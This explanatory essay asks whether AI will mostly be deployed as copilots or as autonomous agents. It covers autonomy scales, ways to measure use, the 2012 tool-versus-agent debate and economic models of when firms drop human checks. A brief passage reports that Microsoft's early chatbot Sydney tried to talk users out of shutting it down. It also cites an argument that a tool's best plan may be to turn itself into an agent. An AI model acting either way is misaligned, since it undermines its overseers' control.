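# Forecasting whether AI will be deployed mainly as copilots or as autonomous agents

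## Copilots, autonomous agents, and what it means for one to dominate

Products built on large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, broadly take two forms. A copilot suggests or does small pieces of work while a person directs and checks each piece. An autonomous agent receives a goal, chooses and takes many steps towards it with software tools, and returns a result that a person checks at the end or not at all. An employer deciding whom to train, or a regulator writing rules on human oversight, would like to know which form will dominate in a few years. Any forecast must first define where a copilot ends and an agent begins, and what to count when comparing them.

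### The same bug, fixed both ways

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong sales tax whenever a customer enters a discount code. A programmer working with a copilot reads the complaint, guesses which file holds the tax calculation and opens it. She sees that the code applies the tax before the discount and starts typing a correction. The copilot suggests the rest of the line, which she accepts or rejects. She then asks the copilot for a test that would have caught the error, reads the draft, changes a number and runs it. She looks at each piece of the AI's work before the next one begins.

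With an autonomous agent, she pastes in the complaint and asks for a fix. The agent searches the code for the tax calculation, runs the shop's existing tests, edits the file, and writes a new test. It finds that the edit has broken the refund page, repairs that, and proposes the whole change for merging. She reads the change once, at the end, though she may not read it if she is busy and the tests pass.

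The corrected line of code could be the same whether a copilot or an autonomous agent was used. The two cases differ in how many decisions a person made along the way, and in whether a person would have seen an early mistake before later steps depended on it.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own can only produce text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, turns that text into actions. The software around the model, which engineers call the scaffold or harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, a list of tools the model may call, a note of the current folder and a set of permissions. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as one to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends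 the prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model replies with a final message. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

Much of the difference between a copilot and an agent lies in the system's permissions. In Codex, these cover which folders the system may write to, what network access it has, and when it must ask the user before running a command. A programmer who makes it ask every time is back to checking each piece of work, while one who doesn't sees mainly the result.

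*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, treats the model and harness together as the agent. It treats verification as a separate element, in which a program, a person or another model compares the outcome with what the task required, either during the work or afterward. On that account, a copilot and an autonomous agent may share a model and even a harness, but differ in when a person verifies the work. However, the survey's definition of a work agent is broad enough to include a system that only answers questions about a supplied text, as long as someone has delegated the answering and checks the answers.

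*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no standard definition of an AI agent and compares two leading developers' wording. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A product that picks its own steps but stops for approval before each one would seem to meet Anthropic's definition but not OpenAI's. The word "agent" in a product announcement or survey answer is therefore weak evidence about autonomy.

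The word "copilot" is somewhat more reliable. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, examined 22 systems to see whether the labels match how engineers build them. Typical copilots made two model calls per task, one to work out what the user wanted and one to do it, and the user could inspect the result of each action. Coding agents made an open-ended number of calls and showed the user only the final result. GitHub, which makes the best-known programming copilot, says in its FAQ that it chose "copilot" over "autopilot" because a developer should review the code before running it. However, two research prototypes that their makers called copilots, one for farm data and one for choosing factory equipment, gave the user only the final result. GitHub's product has also since added an agent mode, and vendors are renaming copilots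 as agents. Weber classified the systems alone, largely from vendors' documents, and draws no conclusions about how common each form is.

### Autonomy as a scale

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, the person does the whole job. Around the middle, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. One level up, it carries out the action unless the person stops it in time. At the highest level, the computer acts on its own and decides whether to tell anyone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea of graded automation from these ten levels, through the levels of driving automation, to a five-level scale for AI agents, which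 it adopts for grading risk.

That scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the role left to the user. The paper illustrates all five levels with the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research and opens the sources. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report on demand and completes lines of code. |
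| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads the reports; the user keeps the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, and asks the user which literature to pursue. The user can comment or pause the work, but cannot take it over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent picks its own datasets and methods. It returns to the user for a password, an access key or a yes to the report's format. |
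| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

The model, the tools and the computer are the same in every row. Feng and colleagues argue from this that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent can consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. A better model therefore doesn't move a product up the table unless someone also changes the product's design or settings.

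Feng and colleagues apply the copilot metaphor to level 1. Level 2 is harder to classify, because the agent does some tasks on its own but the user can see all of its work, edit it directly and take control. At level 3 the user may no longer be able to edit the work or take control. The boundary between copilot and autonomous agent is therefore best drawn between levels 2 and 3, although only levels 4 and 5 clearly fit the definition of an autonomous agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, sets a lower boundary and counts products as agents from level 2 upwards. Anyone who combines the Index's data with a different boundary risks counting the same product as both a copilot and an autonomous agent.

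Whole products are also hard to classify because most of them span a range of levels. Staufer and colleagues found that ordinary chat in ChatGPT is at level 1, while the agent that acts on websites reaches level 4. On platforms where businesses build their own agents, the level differs between setup and operation. The employee who sets up the automation works with AI help at level 1 or 2. Once the automation is live, an incoming email or a changed database entry can trigger it, and it often runs at levels 3 to 5 with nobody involved.

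Users can sometimes change how autonomous a product is with a keystroke. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a page of documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, lists six settings. In Manual mode, the program can read files freely but asks before most edits, commands and network requests. Another mode lets it edit files without asking. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user, and a mode meant for isolated machines runs nearly everything unchecked. A forecast about human oversight should count auto mode as an autonomous agent because it has no human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve, correct or complete the work before it takes effect.

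### What to count

Even with the boundary between copilots and agents defined, "most AI use will be agentic" can't be judged true or false until we specify how to measure use. At a hypothetical company, staff run 900 copilot sessions and 100 agent sessions in a week. Each copilot session uses 5,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) and does ten minutes of skilled human work. Each agent session uses 500,000 tokens and does two hours of such work.

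| Unit of count | Copilots | Agents | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Skilled human time | 150 hours | 200 hours | 57% |
| Tokens | 4.5 million | 50 million | 92% |

Depending on what is counted, copilots dominate by a factor of nine or agents dominate by a factor of eleven. Counting users gives a third answer. If 300 people ran these sessions and 40 of them started an agent at least once, agents reached 13% of users, and nearly all of those 40 probably also used a copilot in the same week.

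Let s be the agents' share of sessions, and r the ratio of an agent session's size to a copilot session's size in a given unit, such as tokens or human time. The agents' share of the total in that unit is then sr / (sr + 1 − s), which exceeds one half when s exceeds 1 / (1 + r). In the example, r is 100 for tokens, so agents account for most tokens once they make up about 1% of sessions. For human time, r is 12 and the threshold is about 8%. For sessions themselves, it is 50%. Two forecasters who expect the same future could therefore give dates years apart for when agents take over, because one is measuring tokens and the other human time.

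Even a measure based on tokens requires deciding which tokens to count. Bolin explains that Codex sends the model the whole history again at every step, with the new tool output added to the end. An agent that takes 100 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens, produces a history of 100,000 tokens, but the model receives about 5 million because it gets the early parts up to 100 times. The provider can store and reuse most of that computation, so cost grows much more slowly than the raw count. Agents will therefore look far more dominant if we count tokens processed than if we count new text or money spent.

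Counting tasks is unreliable because tasks change size as autonomy rises. In an essay on how people and agents share work, Microsoft describes four patterns in software engineering. The person starts as an author who accepts suggested lines, then becomes an editor of drafted features, a director who hands over entire tasks, and finally an orchestrator of several agents working through a backlog. The AI's unit of work grows from a line of code to a whole backlog, so a count that treats each as one task will badly understate how much agents do. The value of the work would be the fairest measure, but it is also the hardest to observe.

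### Questions that a source could settle

A usable forecasting question specifies a population, a unit, a threshold, a date and the source that will be used to resolve it. The three questions below meet these requirements, and each uses a different sense of "dominate".

1. Defaults. On 31 December 2027, will Anthropic's documentation list, as the built-in starting mode for new interactive terminal sessions of Claude Code on every plan, a mode that runs routine commands without asking the user?
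2. Products. Will the edition of the AI Agent Index that covers products available on 31 December 2027 place more than half of them at level 4 or 5, taking the top of each product's reported range?
3. Sessions. In the last quarter of 2027, will more than half of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that does not ask the user before routine commands, according to figures that Anthropic publishes by 30 June 2028?

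According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on three of its plans began starting in auto mode on 14 August 2026. By November, Anthropic listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on all plans, for users with a recent version. The answer to the question about defaults at the end of 2027 therefore depends on whether some incident or law forces a retreat. Organisations with a medical-privacy configuration still start in Manual mode, so the question should specify in advance whether they count as an exception to "every plan".

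The Index's judges are independent, but it covers only a selected set of systems. Staufer and colleagues exclude systems below level 2 and tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, so a "yes" would show that agents had become more autonomous, but not that they had overtaken copilots. The criteria also changed substantially between the 2024 and 2025 editions, and there may be no suitable edition, in which case the question should lapse.

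Only the vendor has the session data. Anthropic released shares of this kind when it announced the new default and could plausibly do so again, but it chooses whether and when to publish. Starting mode is also an imperfect measure, since users can switch partway through a session. The same question about tokens instead of sessions would deserve a much higher probability, for the reason shown in the formula above.

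All three questions are narrow, and two of them concern a single product in a single trade. Most people have in mind something closer to what share of AI's work across the economy, weighted by value, is used without a person having checked the steps. No regular publication measures that. A forecaster can still form a view on it, but has to build it from narrower questions like these and say how much weight each one gets.

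## The argument over whether tools give way to agents

The argument over whether tools would give way to agents began in 2012, years before anyone could buy a copilot or an agent built on a language model. Participants cared mainly about safety and wrote about "tools" rather than copilots. But they also predicted what people would build and use, and some of those predictions can now be checked.

### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

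The Singularity Institute, a small organisation, warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine more capable than people at every kind of thinking, could wipe out humanity unless its goals were right. Donors kept asking the charity evaluator GiveWell about the Institute. Holden Karnofsky (2012), GiveWell's co-executive director at the time, objected in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the Institute simply assumed such a machine would be an agent.

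He described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely results and the other options that scored well. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it.

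Karnofsky argued that practically all software could run as a tool and usually did. He also thought, without high confidence, that intelligence involves listing and scoring possible actions before carrying any of them out. If programmers can separate calculating from executing, they can leave out the executing, and he concluded that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work".

Karnofsky's tool is narrower than a copilot, which may edit a file once the user agrees. When critics said a tool would need to act to collect data, he answered that people could give it more autonomy by letting it skip particular steps of human review, one domain at a time, after experience had shown that those steps worked. Others said people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He called that shortsighted and said it required security measures, which is an answer about what people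 ought to do. His forecast is therefore weaker than it first sounds. He thought that advanced AI could be a tool, and would be one unless somebody had a reason to go further.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Institute, replied the same year that explaining a plan to a user can be as hard as making one. Suppose a tool proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure a cancer. Nobody can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted, so the user must run experiments or trust the answer. The more often users trust answers without checking them, the less it matters that a person formally makes the decision.

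Yudkowsky also disputed the claim about ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without a person's approval. People notice the programs that ask for their input and overlook the far larger number that don't. He argued that designers include a person when the advice is worth the trouble of getting it, and that it usually isn't.

These examples seem to refute Karnofsky's generalisation about software, but they are a weaker guide to language models. A fuel controller does one narrow job within limits that engineers tested beforehand. An agent fixing a sales-tax bug will make choices that no engineer has tested. Yudkowsky's examples apply to such agents only if testing in advance can replace checking during the work.

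Karnofsky later moved some way towards his critics. He announced the shift in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) and gave his reasons in a longer companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, had made him think that an effective agent might be much easier to build than an effective tool. He still saw potential in tools, but he now saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

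### Gwern's case for agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, makes the fullest case that tools will give way to agents. Gwern argues that agents will be both more useful economically and more intelligent.

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one step takes a share p of the total time, eliminating it multiplies the speed by 1/(1 − p). Removing a step that takes 10% of the time increases the speed by about 11%. If a person accounts for half the delay in a process, removing every other delay only doubles the speed.

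The law also implies that the person becomes a bigger obstacle as the AI improves. Take a job in which the AI works for 10 minutes and a person then spends 10 minutes checking.

| Speed of the AI | Time with the check | Time without it | Gain from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 11 minutes | 1 minute | 11 times faster |
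| 100 times faster | 10.1 minutes | 6 seconds | 101 times faster |

Gwern concludes that speed or cost may eventually justify replacing the person with an AI that is worse in many other ways. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the original argument, had made the same prediction, writing that tools "won't remain mere tools for long" because acting makes them faster and more capable.

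The arithmetic is correct, but the human time per job isn't fixed, because people can reorganise their checking. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and each takes the AI a minute to do and a person a minute to check. The job takes 40 minutes. Replacing these checks with a single five-minute check at the end cuts it to 25, and removing all checks cuts it to 20. The single check therefore achieves three quarters of the possible saving with a person still involved. If the AI then becomes ten times faster, the final check takes up five of the remaining seven minutes, which renews the pressure to drop it.

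So Amdahl's law is a good argument for moving from a copilot to an agent that someone checks once, but a weaker one for removing people altogether. It matters most when a single job is urgent. A firm with a queue of insurance claims can hire a second reviewer and finish twice as many a day, though each claim takes just as long. Adding reviewers doesn't help traders competing over microseconds. The law also covers only time. Whether a faster process is worth its extra mistakes depends on how much harm the mistakes do, which economists have modelled formally.

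Gwern adds that people want results more than advice. For example, a driver who wants to reach a destination still has to drive there after being given a route. The argument is persuasive for commuting and most bug fixes, but less so for choosing a house or writing a wedding speech, where part of what people want is to make the choices themselves.

#### Can an agent do worse than a tool?

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match a tool and sometimes beat it. An agent can choose to only communicate, in which case it behaves as a tool, and it can act where acting helps. In symbols, if T is the set of things a tool can do, A is a larger set that contains T, and U(x) is the value of doing x, then the maximum of U over A is at least the maximum of U over T.

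That is true of a system that always picks the best option, and Gwern attaches similar conditions, requiring that the agent have enough data to learn when not to act and a long enough future to benefit from its experiments. Real systems choose using estimates, which can be wrong. For example, compared with a tool whose every suggestion a clerk checks correctly, an agent that handles refund requests might save $4 of the clerk's time when it is right and lose $200 when it is wrong. With an error rate of p, the average gain per request is 4(1 − p) − 200p dollars, which is positive only when p is below about 2%. At an error rate of 5%, the shop loses about $6 per request.

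If the agent can tell which requests it is likely to get wrong, it can pass those to the clerk, and Gwern's proof still holds. Otherwise, the agent's extra freedom leaves the shop worse off than a tool would. Learning which requests to pass on also costs money, because the agent needs experience of situations in which it should have held back.

The shop also has to trust that the agent *will* hold back, which is a stronger requirement than knowing that it can. An agent with access to the payment system is a risk even when it is only giving advice, because an attacker or a misread instruction could cause it to use that access. A cautious owner may remove the access, which reduces the agent to a tool.

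Karnofsky and Gwern both hold that a developer can turn an agent into a tool by leaving out the step where it acts. Karnofsky infers that developers can stop there, while Gwern infers that competition will keep them from stopping. Even if Gwern's argument were flawless, it would show only that the best systems will be able to act. How much autonomy they have in use is a separate design decision, as Feng and colleagues point out. Gwern could therefore be right about what companies build even if people mostly use copilots.

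#### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Most of Gwern's essay is about learning, and it argues that a system that can choose what to look at, compute and try should become more intelligent than one that only processes what people give it. In a toy problem that illustrates the difference, points on a line from 0 to 1 are labeled "no" below a hidden threshold and "yes" above it, and a learner must locate the threshold to within 0.001. A learner given labels for random points needs roughly a thousand of them. If it can choose the points, it needs only ten, because it can ask about the middle of the remaining range each time and discard the half that doesn't contain the threshold.

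One of Gwern's practical examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. It first learned to predict moves in recorded human games, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Another example is robotics. A collection of random arm movements will contain few or no successful grips, so a robot has to try things, keep what nearly worked and try again.

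However, many of the essay's examples involve no action in the outside world. Gwern counts it as an action when a neural network selects which parts of its input get more computation, or when a training program selects the next batch of examples. A copilot that completes a line of code can benefit from both. AlphaGo's self-play took place in training, before it faced human champions. A company can let a model act freely during training and then sell it as a copilot, so the argument is better evidence of how companies will train models than of how customers will use them. It would apply directly to use if models learned mainly by acting for customers, because agents would then improve faster than copilots.

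Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* gives a different reason to expect tools to turn into agents. A good plan makes full use of the available resources, including the AI itself, so for almost any goal, the best plan a powerful tool can offer may be to turn itself into an agent with that goal. This argument depends on the user asking for an open-ended plan. One commenter observed that Google Maps doesn't give a route to Timbuktu when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Something similar could happen without superintelligence. An assistant asked how to clear a backlog of bugs may well recommend an agent, though a person still decides whether to follow the advice.

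### Reasons to expect people to stay involved

Language models complicated the argument about learning because they acquired most of their general ability by predicting existing text, without acting on anything. One reply to Gwern starts from this fact and argues that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. In this account, a very large predictive model provides most of the ability, and a comparatively small amount of further training adapts it for conversation or action. This helps explain why the same model can be used in both a copilot and an agent, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often people will use each.

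*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) questions the framing of tools versus agents. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a text, designing a circuit or developing a new service. Some of these services would be agents, but he doubted the value of a single general agent pursuing open-ended goals of its own, because he thought the services together could do everything useful that it could. He still thought people were likely to build one "unless actively prevented".

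Drexler's account is consistent with the spread of autonomous agents that do bounded tasks, though it is easy to misread as a forecast that copilots will win. A coding agent that takes hundreds of steps to fix one bug and then stops is both an autonomous agent in the sense used here and a bounded service in his. He was less accurate about how developers would assemble AI abilities. He expected separate components for different tasks, but one language model now translates, programs and converses.

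His argument about which decisions people will hand over is more useful for this forecast. He expected competition to push control to AI where speed is critical, as in missile defence. He saw little such pressure for strategic decisions, which are slower and have higher stakes. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a leader loses little by keeping the final choice.

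If Drexler is right, agents would make the overwhelming majority of decisions but people would make most of the important ones, so which kind of deployment is dominant depends on whether decisions are counted equally or weighted by importance. The argument is weakest on how much the human choice would matter. Drexler notes that under time pressure a leader could scan a menu of options and make "a quick, gut choice". A leader who did that with options an AI had selected would be close to the approver on Feng and colleagues' scale, and would depend heavily on what the AI had left out.

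In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from the history of technology. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without acting as independent beings. They expect people and organisations to keep control of AI, and they expect controlling it to become a growing part of human work.

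Their argument depends on separating invention, innovation and diffusion, which happen at different speeds. In slides on the paper, Narayanan gives an example from programming, where language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the innovation, and diffusion begins when individuals use such products to make simple apps. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in safety-critical fields, diffusion lags decades behind technical capability because institutions, organisations and regulators adapt slowly. A forecast of a model's use in hospitals based only on its test scores therefore leaves out innovation and diffusion.

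Slow diffusion is the best reason to distrust Gwern's argument as a guide to timing. Even real competitive pressure can take thirty years to change how a hospital works. The medical-privacy exception to Claude Code's auto mode is a small sign of the same pattern. Slow diffusion doesn't favour copilots everywhere, though. Software firms adopt new tools quickly and can undo many mistakes, so agents could take over programming long before they reach operating theatres. Slow early adoption also doesn't show that people will ultimately keep control, which needs separate evidence.

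### Scoring the old predictions

In April 2023, less than a month after the release of GPT-4, West (2023) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum who had been right, in a post titled *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* Those who replied disagreed about the facts as well as about who had been right.

JP Addison thought both sides were "fairly wrong". Single systems had become useful for far more things than the tool camp would have predicted, but they were also "extremely non-agentic", and Addison had expected such general ability to require agency. After rereading Karnofsky, Addison gave him some credit for having argued only that AI need not be an agent. A commenter named Habryka doubted that the systems were so passive, citing conversations in which Sydney, Microsoft's early chatbot, tried to talk users out of shutting it down. Another commenter, RobertM, called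 the distinction between tools and agents confused. He argued that if a system's plans are good enough to steer the world, it hardly matters for safety whether the system or a person carries them out. He may be right about safety, but who carries out the plans still matters for forecasting oversight or employment.

Daniel Kokotajlo thought AI was heading towards agents by default, and only he offered a test. He would count himself very wrong if, five years on, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without people or to learn as they went along, and no coordinated slowdown explained it.

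The five years end in April 2028, but the result is already fairly clear. Coding agents such as Codex take long series of actions without people, so the conditions for Kokotajlo being wrong no longer all hold. Addison's "extremely non-agentic" was a fair description of early 2023 but soon became outdated. However, both judgements are about what systems can do, so Kokotajlo would also be right if capable agents spent most of their time waiting for approval.

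Karnofsky was right that very general AI could work as a tool, because the first widely used chatbots did. This counts against strong versions of the view that a system must act to become generally capable. Gwern was right that programming was moving from tools toward agents, as Claude Code's switch to auto mode shows. That shift looks rather like the one Karnofsky described in 2012, with people removing review steps one at a time. The evidence outside programming is mixed, and Staufer and colleagues still place ordinary chat in ChatGPT at the lowest level of autonomy.

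Much of the rest is too vague to score. Karnofsky attached no date or measure to "default picture", so it could refer to the first general systems or to all of them. Gwern predicts that users will prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", but allows that regulation, fear of rare disasters and other obstacles may slow or stop adoption while the pressure to adopt them remains, so almost any number of surviving copilots would fit his prediction. Drexler doesn't define the boundary between tactical and strategic decisions.

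Narayanan and Kapoor's claim of a decades-long lag could turn out to be false, but nobody will be able to check it for a long time, and they would first have to list the fields it covers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to the essay, they accept that their worldview can look almost tautological and say that contradictory worldviews can "each seem tautological to those who subscribe to them".

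Gwern's claim is the easiest of these to make testable, because a number could replace "considerably worse". A testable version would predict that, for tasks where an unsupervised agent's errors cost less than the checking needed to prevent them, most firms will stop approving individual steps within, say, two years. Testing it would require estimates of both costs.

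## Economic models of when a firm removes the human

A firm deciding whether to keep a person in the loop has to weigh the cost of checking against the cost of the errors that checking would catch. Economists have recently built models in which a firm picks the cheapest way to divide a job between people and AI. These models go further than Amdahl's law because they count mistakes as well as delay. Some imply that most human checks will disappear, and others that people will stay permanently. They differ mainly in their assumptions about how long it takes to check AI work and how much it costs to make the AI reliable.

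### One check for several steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, treat a job as a fixed sequence of steps. They call a step manual if a person does it, augmented if the AI does it and a person checks the result, and automated if the AI does it and uses the result in its own next step without a human check. A chain is a series of consecutive AI steps in which a person checks only the last one's result.

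Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. She could ask the AI only to write the draft, or ask it to find and analyse the data as well. She reads one draft either way, but the draft is more likely to be wrong if the AI does all three steps, because it could have made a mistake at any of them. People using a copilot check each step separately, whereas an autonomous agent completes a long chain of steps before anyone checks the result.

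Let q be the chance that the AI gets a step right, and t the minutes a person needs to write the request and check the result. If the result is wrong, the AI tries again, so a checked step takes 1/q attempts and t/q minutes of the person's time on average. A chain of n steps checked only at the end succeeds with probability qⁿ, because every step must be right, so it takes t/qⁿ minutes on average. A longer chain still needs only one check per attempt, but each attempt is more likely to fail.

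Suppose a job has five steps, and each takes a person 10 minutes to do by hand or 3 minutes to check after an AI does it. Doing everything by hand takes 50 minutes. If the AI gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, and redoes any work that fails a check, then checking every step takes an average of 15/q minutes, and a single 3-minute check at the end takes an average of 3/q⁵ minutes.

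| AI's success rate per step | Check every step | Check after steps 2 and 5 | Check once, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30 minutes | 36 minutes | 96 minutes |
| 0.67 | 22.4 minutes | 16.7 minutes | 22.2 minutes |
| 0.80 | 18.8 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 9.2 minutes |
| 0.95 | 15.8 minutes | 6.8 minutes | 3.9 minutes |

When each step succeeds 95% of the time, checking once at the end takes a quarter as long as checking after each of the five steps. At 50%, the whole chain succeeds only once in 32 attempts on average, and the person would finish sooner by hand. Near 67%, the two approaches take equal time, but two checks would be faster than either. The firm can therefore move from a copilot to an agent in stages, by spacing the checks further apart.

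#### Why small improvements can cause sudden changes

In this example, working by hand is cheapest when q is below 0.3. Between 0.3 and 0.5, it is cheapest to check after each of the five steps. The cheapest number of checks then falls to three for q up to about 0.62, two up to about 0.75, and one above that. Raising q from 0.49 to 0.51 would eliminate two of the five checks, but raising it from 0.76 to 0.99 would eliminate none.

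Demirer and colleagues call such points reorganisation thresholds and show that they also affect how much a better model is worth. In their two-step example, doing both steps by hand takes 14 units of time. As AI quality rises from 0.5 to 0.92 on a scale that ends at 1, the firm uses the AI only for the easy step, and the time needed falls smoothly to about 10.3 units. At 0.92 the firm switches abruptly to chaining both steps, and the time keeps falling without a jump, reaching 4 units at a quality of 1. The last 0.08 of quality therefore saves more time than the previous 0.42.

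A forecaster could therefore miss the switch by extrapolating from a period when better models barely changed human oversight. The change would probably look smoother across a whole economy, because thresholds vary between jobs.

#### Why neighbouring steps matter

Because of chaining, we can't reliably forecast automation by asking which tasks AI does better or more cheaply than people. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps.

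| Step | Time by hand | Time to check | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 0.95 |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 0.90 |

If the firm considers each step separately, it is cheaper to do A and B by hand and give only C to the AI, for a total cost of 35.4. Having the AI do all three in a chain, with one check after C, costs 4/(0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), or 15.6. The firm gives step B to the AI even though the AI fails at it 70% of the time, because keeping a person there would break the chain and bring back the expensive work on step A.

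The order of the steps matters for the same reason. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. The firm does best without AI if the two kinds alternate, but if the steps that suit AI are next to each other, chaining them cuts the total from 28 to about 24. Two occupations with the same share of tasks that AI can do might therefore end up with very different amounts of autonomy.

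#### What the model leaves out

These results depend on the final check taking no longer than a check of one step. But reviewing a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) that touches forty files usually takes longer than reviewing one line. If each extra step in the five-step job added one minute to the final check, that check would take 7 minutes and beat five separate checks only when q exceeded 0.83, up from 0.67. Demirer and colleagues point out that chaining is still worthwhile as long as the extra checking time is less than the time the added step would take on its own.

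The model also treats every attempt as independent, so an AI that keeps trying will eventually succeed. In practice, an AI that has misunderstood a tax rule will probably misunderstand it again. Another assumption is that the firm always keeps the last check, which works perfectly. We can therefore use the model to predict how far apart the checks will be, but not whether a firm will drop them altogether.

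### Adding the errors that a check misses

Dropping the human check becomes an option for a firm when checks are imperfect and errors cost money. If an attempt is right with probability p and the check misses a share m of wrong results, the person accepts an attempt with probability A = p + (1 − p)m. The work takes 1/A attempts on average, and the accepted result is wrong with probability (1 − p)m/A.

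In the five-step job with q = 0.95, suppose a person checking a single step misses 10% of errors and a person checking only the finished job misses 30%. The second rate is higher because a mistake in step two may be hard to spot by step five.

| Arrangement | Human time | Chance that the finished job is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check every step | 15.7 minutes | 2.6% |
| Check once, at the end | 3.6 minutes | 8.1% |
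| No check | None | 22.6% |

Of these three arrangements, having no check is cheapest if a wrong result costs the firm less than about 24 minutes of work, one check at the end is cheapest between about 24 minutes and 3.7 hours, and checking every step is cheapest above that. A firm could therefore sensibly let the same AI sort internal notes unsupervised, review its work once when it fixes a web page, and use it as a copilot when preparing a tax return.

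The result depends heavily on how many errors the final check catches. If a person could catch 90% of errors at the end too, the chance of a wrong result with one check would fall from 8.1% to 2.8%, barely more than with five checks. Checking every step would then be worthwhile only if an error cost more than about 80 hours of work. Better tools for reviewing finished work could therefore encourage autonomy as much as better models do.

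### Testing the chaining model on real jobs

Demirer and colleagues tested whether AI use clusters as their model predicts. They took lists of tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and used Anthropic's Economic Index, which classifies conversations with Claude, to identify which tasks people do with AI. O\*NET doesn't give the order of tasks, so they asked a language model to supply it. They repeated some tests on 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement, for which practitioners had recorded the order.

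AI-assisted tasks tended to appear next to one another. Runs of these tasks averaged 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, in both cases longer than when the researchers shuffled the tasks at random. But averages this close to one mean that most runs consisted of a single task.

They then compared similar tasks in different occupations. People were 11 percentage points more likely to do a task with AI if the task immediately before or after it was also AI-assisted. This difference fell to between 4 and 6 points after they controlled for occupation family or activity type. Tasks two places away made no clear difference. In the business processes, AI was used less when the AI-friendly steps were scattered, as the model predicts. The estimates for occupations were too imprecise to show such an effect.

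This is reasonable evidence that the position of a task matters, but weaker evidence that people have stopped checking. In the tests, a task counts as done by AI whether the person worked with the AI or handed the task over, so a run of three such tasks could be three separate copilot sessions. Neighbouring tasks may also share another feature that encourages AI use, such as being done at a keyboard. The researchers describe their findings as associations. A direct test would record where people checked the work.

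### When reliability is expensive

In the chaining model, AI improves at no cost to the firm. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, assume instead that the firm must pay for each improvement in accuracy. They reach a conclusion more favourable to people, arguing that partial automation, in which AI does part of a task and people do the rest, is often the cheapest arrangement even in the long run.

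The model compares the cost of making an AI more accurate with the value of the labour that accuracy saves. The cost rises steeply because more data, more training and a larger AI model each bring diminishing returns. The model measures the labour saved by how much uncertainty the AI removes. If a biologist must identify an animal from 500 equally likely species and the AI narrows the list to five, it has removed about 74% of the uncertainty, which the model counts as 74% of the work. The firm stops improving the AI when the next gain in accuracy costs more than the labour it saves. If that happens before the AI is as accurate as a typical worker, people finish the job.

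To estimate the cost curve, Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition model in 80 configurations, varying the number of categories, the amount of data and the size of the model. For a task with two categories, a small system could replace 80% of the labour, and a larger one with four times the data and a hundred times the training computation could replace 91%. For a task with 500 categories, the same increase in scale raised the share from 35% to 75%.

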